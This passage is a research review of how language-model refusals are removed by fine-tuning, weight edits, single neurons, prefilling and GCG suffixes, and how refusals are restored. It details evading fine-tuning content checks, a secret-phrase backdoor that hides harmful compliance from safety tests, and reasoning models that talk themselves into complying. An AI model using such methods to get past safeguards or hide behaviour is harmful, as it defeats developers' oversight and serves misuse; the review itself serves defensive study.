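Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not affect refusals, except in OLMo 2, where mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed shifted the result by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26.

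These runs used 1,600 examples and 200 updates, but much of the harm came early. In a subset of runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 updates. Training all the weights again weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and the two models Cao and colleagues trained that way ended up answering 41–84% of harmful requests.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) suggests that training on mathematics can be much less safe. It examined models that developers had trained to reason at length about mathematics, science or code. StrongREJECT's requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original chat models, but 60–95% of the time on the reasoning versions. One family of models reached such rates after training on only 1,000 examples. Many of the models produced reasoning that justified complying, for instance by concluding that a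 person asking how to steal card details must be testing a shop's security. Such reasoning appeared in 20–60% of the successes.

The two findings on mathematics are compatible if the form of the answers matters more than their subject. Training on short solutions to school problems may barely change a model's response to a harmful request, whereas training on long chains of reasoning changes how it approaches every request. Yong and Bach also set a low threshold for harm on a five-point scale, which would raise their figures. Their results may help explain why the three DeepSeek-derived reasoning models in the GRP-Obliteration study had success rates of 40–59% before the attack began.

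### Restoring refusals with one example

Training can restore a model's refusals as quickly as it removes them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from three models by training them on 100 harmful examples. To restore refusals, they then trained each model for ten passes on a single example that paired a general request for help getting past security checks with a short refusal.

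| Model | Original success rate | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair returned each model's rate of harmful answers to roughly where it started, or slightly lower. Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six, because it had never been very safe. The repair worked just as well after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and it hardly changed the models' scores on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for. Those scores don't measure whether a repaired model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program.

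As with the attacks, the count of one example leaves out the work of selecting it, since an algorithm chose the refusal from 256 candidates. But the choice matters less than this search suggests. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 refusals on different subjects, using an unaligned Llama 2 with a success rate of 95.2%. The least effective refusal, about malware, reduced the rate to 16.4%, and the three general ones reduced it to 0.3% or less.

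They also repaired OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the company's service required at least ten examples. Harmless training on database queries had raised the success rate from 0% to only 12.4%, so there was much less damage to repair. This test isn't evidence that one example can repair a closed model after a deliberate attack.

Other studies support the general finding with slightly larger numbers of examples. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to undo the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 to undo the effect of 5,000. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to a model's reasoning training, and the model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests.

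The timing of the safety examples may also matter. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with their 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo was still 23.0%. The harmful examples counteracted the refusals throughout that training, whereas a repair uses only safety examples, after the harmful training has ended.

### When each result holds

The next table lists the main results and the conditions each team worked under. The tests and judges differ, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

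| Study and model | Training data | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful requests with answers | 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Russinovich and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | 1 mild request, with a judge scoring the answers | 13% to 93% |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1, all weights | 100 harmless examples | 6.2% to 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1, LoRA | 100 harmless examples | 6.2% to 2.4% |
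| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 1 refusal | 95.5% to 0.0% |

A deliberate attack is the most dependable way to remove refusals. It worked to some degree on every model in these studies, and the attacker can check the result and train longer if necessary. Whether training removes refusals by accident depends on the style and amount of data, the training method and sometimes the random seed, so a developer can't assume either outcome.

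The repair is reliable in these tests, but it can only restore refusals that a model had before, and it depends on someone wanting the model to refuse. The success of both the repair and the attacks suggests that each makes a small change to the same behaviour and leaves most of what the model has learned about harmful requests in place.

All the open-weight models named here are small or medium-sized, most with 7 to 32 billion weights. The largest was a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, which Zhang and colleagues repaired within ten passes. The results for closed models come from a few versions of GPT, whose developer controls how the training works.

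### Who can retrain a model

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use any of these methods on it. GRP-Obliteration requires control over how the model samples its answers, how a judge scores them and how the weights change. The attacker works on a private copy, so no company can inspect the training data or block the result. Russinovich and colleagues withheld their code to limit misuse and offered it on request for legitimate research, but their paper explains the method.

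Customers of a fine-tuning service have less control, since they usually just upload examples and the company does the training, but that was enough for the attack with ten examples. In 2023, the checks on OpenAI's service flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. OpenAI's separate moderation tool caught only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100, so better checks were already possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged the ten examples with the obedient character.

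Later attacks got past the checks on newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites a team that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Halloran cites another that reduced GPT-4o's refusals by up to 95.8% with a dataset that hid harmful examples (2% of the total) among harmless ones. Companies may have tightened their checks since then, but screening for harmful content can't stop an attacker who chooses ordinary instructions known to weaken refusals.

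A company can also test the model after training. Microsoft advises teams that adapt a model to test its safety as well as its abilities. These tests should catch most accidental damage, but a determined attacker can evade them. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. The model complied with 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase, which might well pass a safety test, and with 63.3% of the same requests when the phrase was added.

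A fine-tuning service could repair every customer's model before releasing it, whether or not a test had found a problem. Zhang and colleagues tested repair with a single refusal example on models with a secret phrase of this kind. The attack success rate on requests containing the phrase fell from 92.7% to 0% on Llama 3.1 and from 82.4% to 18.2% on Mistral. The service would need to keep control of the weights, because a customer who could download the repaired model could train it again.

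## Why so small a change can be enough

Researchers have four main explanations for why refusal is so easy to remove or bypass. Safety training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. A few internal components may control whether the model refuses. Some attacks may change what the model classifies as harmful. Because software picks each token partly at random, some attempts succeed by luck.

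### The first few words of an answer

Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest much as it was in the base model. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals tend to start the same way. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When researchers started the answers of base models, which have had no safety training, with refusal phrases of this kind, the Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, and base models have already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of making only the opening of a refusal likely.

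To see whether real chat models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers, written in advance, to a chat model and its base model. At each token they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D* = Σ *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)),

where *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token *t*. Suppose the chat model starts with a refusal word 98% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. Treating all other words as one alternative, *D* is about 2.2. If the probabilities at a later position are 52% and 50%, *D* is less than 0.001. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

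Blocking the first token of a harmful answer is enough to make a model look safe. In the extreme case, the model gives that token a probability of zero and each later token a probability of one, given the tokens before it. The model never produces the answer by itself, but it completes the answer for anyone who supplies the first token.

This explains why prefilling works. When Llama 2 was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced a harmful continuation 42% of the time, and with the first 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time. It also explains why a suffix search can succeed by optimising only for an agreeable opening.

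Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and their probabilities changed most. The researchers then repeated the attack with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. The penalty reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama 2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because the researchers limited how much the predictions for the first tokens could change and measured the effect. A company could add such a penalty to its fine-tuning service, but an attacker with a private copy of the weights would leave it out.

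### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to recover once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful instructions. In reward training, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that would be penalised.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Before computing probabilities, a model gives each token a score. If the correct next token has probability *p*, the slope of the training loss with respect to that token's score has size

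1 − *p*.

During training, a token produces a large update if the model gave it a probability of 1%, and hardly any if it gave it 99%. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts much of what follows, so most of the training signal comes from the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that training signals concentrate on early tokens, partly because those tokens influence every later prediction.

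Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes a model that is almost certain of each later token, but they measured an average probability of only about 0.5 for those tokens. At that value the slope is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why training changes the opening more than the rest, but not why it would leave the rest unchanged.

### Teaching models to refuse later

If the problem is a lack of practice, developers can train the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, often paired with part of a harmful answer followed abruptly by a refusal. Prefilling then succeeded 3–5% of the time, down from 42–57%. The gradient search GCG still worked, but its success rate fell from 37% to 18% on one benchmark and from 66% to 19% on another. The model's general helpfulness fell only slightly. Its refusals held up better under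 harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them.

In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same recipe to a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 69–82% to 0.6%. Their full system, which combines the resulting model with the original and a classifier, let through slightly more prefilling attacks (3–6%) but did better against several other jailbreaks.

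Lyu and colleagues found a weakness in this repair. They took an ordinary refusal, cut it off at a random point, added a short harmful passage and let the model continue. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. The next table shows how three kinds of extra training changed the results on Llama 2, with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Extra training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
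|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful passage placed anywhere | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on harmful openings helped in both tests, but much less when the passage came later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is that the model tends to continue whatever it has started, and that making refusals deeper addresses only part of it. Training with passages in random places also reduced GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%, but that test used a standard attack, and attacks adapted to a defence often do far better.

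In another approach, described in *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the risk, commits to a decision, and then replies. Its safety training changed the assessment and the tokens around the decision more than the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision made the replies safer or less safe, so one point in the answer still had a large influence.

Shallow alignment also doesn't fully explain jailbreaks such as poems and stories. It explains why a model keeps going once it has begun to comply, but in these cases the attacker doesn't write the opening of the response. Something in the request must have made the model less likely to start with a refusal.

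### One direction and one neuron

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may help explain why so small a change can be enough. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction, a fixed pattern that is stronger in the activations when a request is harmful.

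When the researchers removed this pattern throughout a model, it stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests. One Gemma model, asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga could be dangerous. The two experiments are good evidence that the pattern affects refusal and isn't just a side effect of it.

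Editing the weights can also remove the direction permanently, and the abliteration method in the previous section is based on this edit. The edit barely changed scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. On HarmBench, edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84% of requests. The three edited Llama 2 models did so for 61–80% of requests without a system prompt but only 4–23% with their default one, so those models could still refuse after the edit.

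Arditi and colleagues also tested how an optimised suffix affects the refusal direction in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. Harmful requests normally activated the direction strongly, and adding a random suffix made little difference. The optimised suffix reduced the activation to about the level for harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This connects the suffix to the loss of refusal, but the test covered only one suffix on one small model.

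Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, made a much smaller change by holding one neuron at a fixed value while a model ran. A neuron here is one of the hundreds of thousands or millions of numbers that a model computes in its layers for each token. Seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights then complied with an average of 91.7% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 93.1% when the researchers removed the whole refusal direction.

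As with "one prompt", the count of one neuron doesn't include the search for it. The researchers ranked the neurons using 256 requests, then tried the top five at many values on another 191. Using a fixed value also lowered scores on a knowledge test by 8.8 percentage points on average and by 18.2 on the largest model. A version that adjusted the value to each request almost eliminated this drop and still succeeded 90.4% of the time.

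The researchers did more than switch the neuron off, which would have imitated a harmless request because harmless requests leave its value close to zero. In the six smaller models, they pushed the value three to nine times as far in the opposite direction as harmful requests normally do. A neuron adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity in proportion to its value, so this push is a strong intervention even though it changes only one number. Changing one neuron can therefore override refusal, but this doesn't show that refusal normally depends on that neuron alone.

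### Controlling refusal and storing it

A component can stop refusal without containing what the model has learned about refusing. Kazemi and colleagues found two more neurons in the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model that were each enough to bypass refusal. If one neuron stored the whole behaviour, changing a different one should have left it intact. In four base models, the chosen neurons already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Safety training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

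In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a part of the model that handles only safety. They compared the weights of five small Llama and Qwen models before and after alignment to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then trained the models further on mathematics problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the resulting weight update that lay along these directions made the mathematics training more useful than keeping a random part of the same size, but it also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. When the training data was mixed, removing these directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

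Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate region for safety in the activations. Harmful requests shared their main patterns with mathematics problems, sometimes more than with other harmful text. These results count strongly against the idea that a developer could protect safety by isolating one part of the model. They don't rule out a small component with a large effect on refusal, so they don't necessarily contradict Arditi and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between large groups of directions, a measure that can miss such a component. If two groups each contain 100 directions at right angles to one another and share 99 of them, their overlap is 99%, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses.

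Other work suggests that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability, and found that each had its own direction. Adding any of these directions had a similar effect, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal.

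Russinovich and colleagues ran a related test on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. When they removed four refusal-related directions from the model's activity, its refusal rate on 42 harmful requests fell from 100% to 28.6%. They then found the corresponding four directions in a copy that had been unaligned using GRP-Obliteration. Removing those directions reduced the refusal rate only to 61.9%. The two sets differed by an average angle of 29 degrees, so the training appears to have shifted the refusal directions without erasing them.

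Guo and colleagues describe fine-tuning damage as a routing failure, in which the model still detects a harmful request but this detection no longer leads to a refusal. After training on 100 harmless examples, signs of refusal still built up through the layers of their Llama model, but signs of compliance grew stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the undamaged model restored 96.9% of the difference between the scores for refusing and complying.

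That number is less informative than it looks, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next token, and copying it would have a large effect wherever the damage began. Guo and colleagues also found that refusals had become 11 times as sensitive to small changes in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. But under the 1 − *p* rule, this measure rises when a model gives refusals a low probability, so the damage could have caused the greater sensitivity. Better evidence for the routing account is that the refusal signal survived and that the model could be repaired easily with ten examples.

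### The model's judgement of harm

An unaligned model might comply because it no longer considers the requests very harmful. Russinovich and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, before and after they unaligned it with one prompt. They asked both versions to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from SORRY-Bench, from 0 for completely harmless to 9 for extremely harmful. If *p*(*i*) is the probability the model gives to rating *i*, its expected rating is

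Σ *i* × *p*(*i*).

A model that is 60% likely to answer 8 and 40% likely to answer 7 has an expected rating of 7.6. The expected rating reflects small changes that don't alter the most likely answer.

After training, the average harmfulness rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, with lower ratings for 93% of the requests and higher ratings for 3%. Ratings fell across many kinds of harm, although the training prompt asked only for a fake news article. Russinovich and colleagues take this as a sign that the training changed the model's general notion of harmfulness.

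The main objection is that a stated rating may differ from what the model represents internally. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement. They also report that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal representation of harm, which agrees with the earlier result for code-writing models that had stopped refusing.

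*HARC* (2026) likewise found that the harm and refusal directions diverge in certain layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal remains. The distinction also makes it less clear what Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction represents. They calculated it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares requests that a model refused with requests that it didn't, which ties the direction more closely to refusal itself.

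GRP-Obliteration could have changed both the model's internal judgement of harm and its stated rating, or only the rating. All the rated requests came from a benchmark of unsafe requests, so the unaligned model might give lower ratings to everything. Its average rating of 5.96 was still above the middle of the scale. The experiment shows a clear change in one model's harm ratings, but not that this change caused the model to comply.

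### Luck

When someone keeps repeating a request, a response can open by chance with something other than a refusal. Because the model's alignment is shallow, it then tends to continue from that opening and comply.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a harmful opening and then continues with a harmful answer 42% of the time, as Llama 2 did after five prefilled tokens. Each attempt then has a 0.42% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 34%. If training reduces the chance of continuing to 2.8%, as in Qi and colleagues' repaired model, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 3%, even though harmful openings are just as common.

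Qi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the direction of this calculation. Before the deeper training, an attack that varied the sampling settings succeeded on 55% of requests from one benchmark and 84% from another. Afterwards, it succeeded on 11% and 1%, respectively.

Chance can't explain the attacks that edit a model's activity. Arditi and colleagues and Kazemi and colleagues set their models to always choose the most likely token, and refusals still disappeared. Chance also doesn't explain why some requests succeed after two attempts and others still fail after thousands. Biroli's barrier model describes that variation statistically, but it doesn't identify what the barrier is inside the language model.

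### Which explanation fits which attack

These explanations describe different stages of producing an answer, so more than one can apply to the same attack. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful, turn that recognition into a refusal, and maintain the refusal as it chooses tokens.

| Attack | Explanation with the best support | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | Safety training concentrates on the opening | How well models can learn to recover from harmful text anywhere in an answer |
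| Optimised suffix | The suffix weakens the refusal signal and makes an agreeable opening likely | Whether this holds beyond the few models studied |
| Repeating the same request | Chance, helped by weak refusal after the opening | Why some requests are so much harder than others |
| Editing weights or activations | A few components can control refusal | Why Llama 2 kept refusing with its system prompt |
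| Further training | The harm signal survives but leads less often to a refusal, especially in the opening | How much the judgement of harm changes too |
| Poems and stories | Mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't carry over to an unfamiliar style | Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and complies anyway |

For an attack that changes only the request, researchers could measure the harm and refusal signals just before the answer begins. A weak harm signal would suggest that the model hadn't recognised the danger. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would suggest that recognising the danger hadn't triggered refusal. If both were strong and the model complied anyway, the cause would more likely be in the choice of tokens.

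Sending the same request repeatedly isolates the effect of luck, because the model's activity before the first token is essentially the same each time and only the random choice of tokens can separate successes from failures. If each attempt also alters the request, researchers can check whether the successful versions produce a weaker refusal signal than the failed ones. If they do, the alterations are doing more than providing extra chances.

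Starting a model's answer with the opening of a refusal tests how deeply training has damaged its safety. Guo and colleagues tried this on two Llama models that had received extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning. In the model with more safety training, the added opening reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 59.6% to 2.1%, so nearly all the damage was in how answers began. In the other, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, which means many answers turned harmful even after starting as refusals. Running the same test on the unaligned Gemma 3 model, and asking it to rate harmless requests as well, would help show whether its judgement of harm had changed.

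## How far the findings carry over to other models and requests

Most of the step and query counts so far come from a few open-weight models and a few overlapping benchmarks. A count measured on one model may not hold for a larger one, for a different kind of request, or for the same company's next release.

### Larger models

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three Qwen2.5 chat models that differ mainly in size. The table gives the computation, in TFLOPs, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests.

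| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Stock templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

A repeat on JailbreakBench, which shares some requests with HarmBench, gave increases of 19.8 times for the gradient search and 2.7 times for templates.

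Much of the twentyfold increase comes from model size, because a model with 14 times as many weights needs 14 times as much computation per token. Using the Tulu 3 base model's figures again as a rough estimate of the computation per step, and adjusting them for the size of the Qwen models, gives about 9 TFLOPs per gradient step on the smallest and 53 on the largest. The ratio is about six rather than 14 because the judge stays the same size. By this estimate, the gradient search needed about two steps on the smallest model and seven or eight on the largest, a little over three times as many. The number of template tries rose about 1.8 times. The larger model was harder to jailbreak, especially with the gradient search, but by much less than a factor of 20.

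Other tests of GCG mostly show the same pattern. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 62.6% on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, 39.9% on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-4o as the judge. These models come from three companies, and the largest also reasons before it answers, so size may explain only part of the difference. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compared Pythia models of different sizes on six tasks. On four of them, extra attack computation generally helped the attacker less against larger models. On the other two, which involved matching passwords and comparing word lengths, size made almost no difference.

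### Later stages of training

Tulu 3 was most resistant after supervised fine-tuning and became easier to jailbreak in the later stages. The effect of each stage depended on the attack. Between DPO and the final version, the computation that templates needed to reach 50% fell from 40.9 to 25.7 TFLOPs, while GCG's hardly changed. The same pattern appeared on JailbreakBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO may overfit to a fixed set of preferences that includes few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers may displace careful refusals. They didn't test either explanation.

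Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found what looks like the opposite in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. GCG jailbroke models that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning more often, and in fewer steps, than models whose developers had used preference training for safety, such as Llama 2. In one case they fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on answers written by the Llama 2 chat model. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five benchmarks, but it was less robust than the chat model, and GCG succeeded on it within the first few steps.

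The two results are compatible. Preference training can strengthen refusals only if its examples reward them, and the Tulu 3 result shows that a later stage can undo some of what an earlier one achieved. A developer can't tell from a training method's name how many steps an attack will need, so it should test the version it plans to release.

Extra safety training can make a particular attack easier. An earlier table showed that GCG jailbroke the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model more often after the extra training. The same happened on JailbreakBench, where ten steps succeeded on 63% of requests to the safety-trained version and 28% of requests to the ordinary one.

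Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG finds strange strings that the training didn't cover. This would explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

The safety-trained model may answer more plain requests, or answer them in a way that the judge marks as harmful, so that more attempts succeed before the search has had any effect. PAIR's results give this some support. Its first query is the plain request, and at small budgets it did better against the safety-trained model than against the ordinary one, although it did worse at larger budgets. Training a model to give safe, helpful replies may also make agreeable openings more common, and those are what GCG searches for. Sending both models the unchanged starting suffix ten times would show how much of the gap exists without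 any search.

### Different kinds of request

The computation needed for a jailbreak varies widely by subject, which a benchmark average doesn't show. On the safety-trained Qwen3 model, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% on harassment and bullying as on cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, which uses other categories, requests for expert advice were the hardest and needed about three times as much as privacy requests, the easiest. Compared with the ordinary model, the extra safety training made harassment much harder to elicit but cybercrime easier per TFLOP.

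Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the differences between categories of harm come from uneven training data, citing a study in which some categories had over three times as many safety examples as others. That would also explain why the order of the categories changes from model to model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government tests on leading systems, describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended subjects and says jailbreaks are often much easier to find elsewhere. Developers have added protections specifically for that subject, so the ease of jailbreaking a small open-weight model with chemical and biological requests is poor evidence about a commercial one.

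The success rate also depends on the benchmark. On GPT-OSS-20B, GCG's success rate was 4.0% on AdvBench but 12.3% on a set of requests for harmful code.

### Moving a suffix to another model

Most attackers can't compute gradients on a closed model, but they can optimise a suffix on an open-weight one and try it elsewhere, which is called transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes using small Vicuna and Guanaco models, then tried them on 388 new requests to commercial models.

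| Target | Plain request | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The claim of broad transfer rests on the figures in the last column. The paper's introduction gives the highest rate as 84%, slightly below the 86.6% in its results. In that column, a request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked, and the fourth suffix was the other three joined together. PaLM 2 also gave eight replies to each prompt. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5.

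More search steps didn't always help. In a run with four source models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models was still going down. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialised. The best number of steps may therefore be smaller for attacking another model than for attacking the source.

Meade and colleagues tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer between models, using 13 open-weight models. They subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it, so that requests a model would have answered anyway didn't count. With the same source models as Zou and colleagues, they found some transfer to models without much safety training, but an average gain of zero on the versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling with about 7 billion weights. Suffixes didn't transfer between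 the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4.

These tests used only 25 requests, so they could have missed small effects. Meade and colleagues argue that GCG fails to find transferable suffixes reliably, not that such suffixes are impossible. An attacker who can make and test many suffixes could still find one that transfers.

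In the newest results, attacks transferred much better within a model family than to other families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised suffixes on Qwen3-4B and tested the successful ones on other models. These suffixes worked about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion weights. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks were prompt injections against AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), so the rates for harmful requests in a chat could differ.

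Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how well the suffixes transferred to Qwen3-8B, which they treated as a closed model. Within ten steps, the suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off.

The paper names Tulu3-8B-DPO as the source model in its description of this test's set-up, but Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights in the results and captions. The source was almost certainly Qwen, because the computation fits it. The paper gives the transferred attack an efficiency of 0.0049 per TFLOP, and dividing the 15% success rate by that figure gives roughly 31 TFLOPs per request. That is enough for about three GCG steps on the Qwen model, where most searches succeed quickly, but less than one on the Tulu 3 model, where a step takes about 59 TFLOPs.

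If the suffixes were optimised on the small Qwen model, the 15% comes from transfer between two generations of one company's models, where transfer is easier. The paper gives no success rate for requests to Qwen3-8B without a suffix, so some of the 15% may not be due to the suffixes.

### Why some suffixes transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models and looked for properties that predict success on new requests. The most useful ones involve the refusal direction described in the previous section. If **a** is the model's activation for the request alone, **a′** its activation with the suffix, and **v** the refusal direction, the suffix's push is

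⟨**a**, **v**⟩ − ⟨**a′**, **v**⟩,

where the brackets measure how far an activation points along the refusal direction. If a request measures 10 and the suffix reduces that to 4, the push is 6. Suffixes with a strong push worked on more requests, and requests that measured low to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one mattered surprisingly little, explaining less than 5% of the variation.

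This account helps explain why suffixes transfer unevenly between models. A suffix has to push against refusal in the new model too, and an ordinary GCG search on one model doesn't ensure that it will. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes transferred better from a more resistant model, Llama 3.2, to a less resistant one, Qwen2.5, than the other way round. This may be because a suffix that overcomes strong refusals pushes harder than the less resistant model requires.

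### Attacks in ordinary language

Attacks that people write in ordinary language seem to transfer more widely. Turning requests into verse, for example, raised the average success rate across 25 models from 8% to 43%, although the poems succeeded much less often on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest set of human attacks, which comes from a competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The organisers, Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on a robust model tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same company shared many weaknesses.

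One template, with only the task changed, worked for 45–58% of the forbidden behaviours on three Gemini models and for 33% on two models from other companies. The organisers also selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which hadn't been in the competition. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20–60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries per behaviour, the success rate was close to 100% for most models.

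These rates don't apply to an average human-written prompt. The organisers chose attacks that had already worked, and fewer than 4% of the original attempts had. Many of the chosen attacks were also prompt injections, which succeeded almost five times as often as direct messages. In both kinds of transfer that succeeded, an attacker can reuse an idea, such as a false change to the system prompt, and adjust the wording for each model. A GCG suffix, by contrast, is an exact string that depends on how one model, or a few, respond to particular tokens.

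### Does a more capable model resist better?

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success of attacks from the competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

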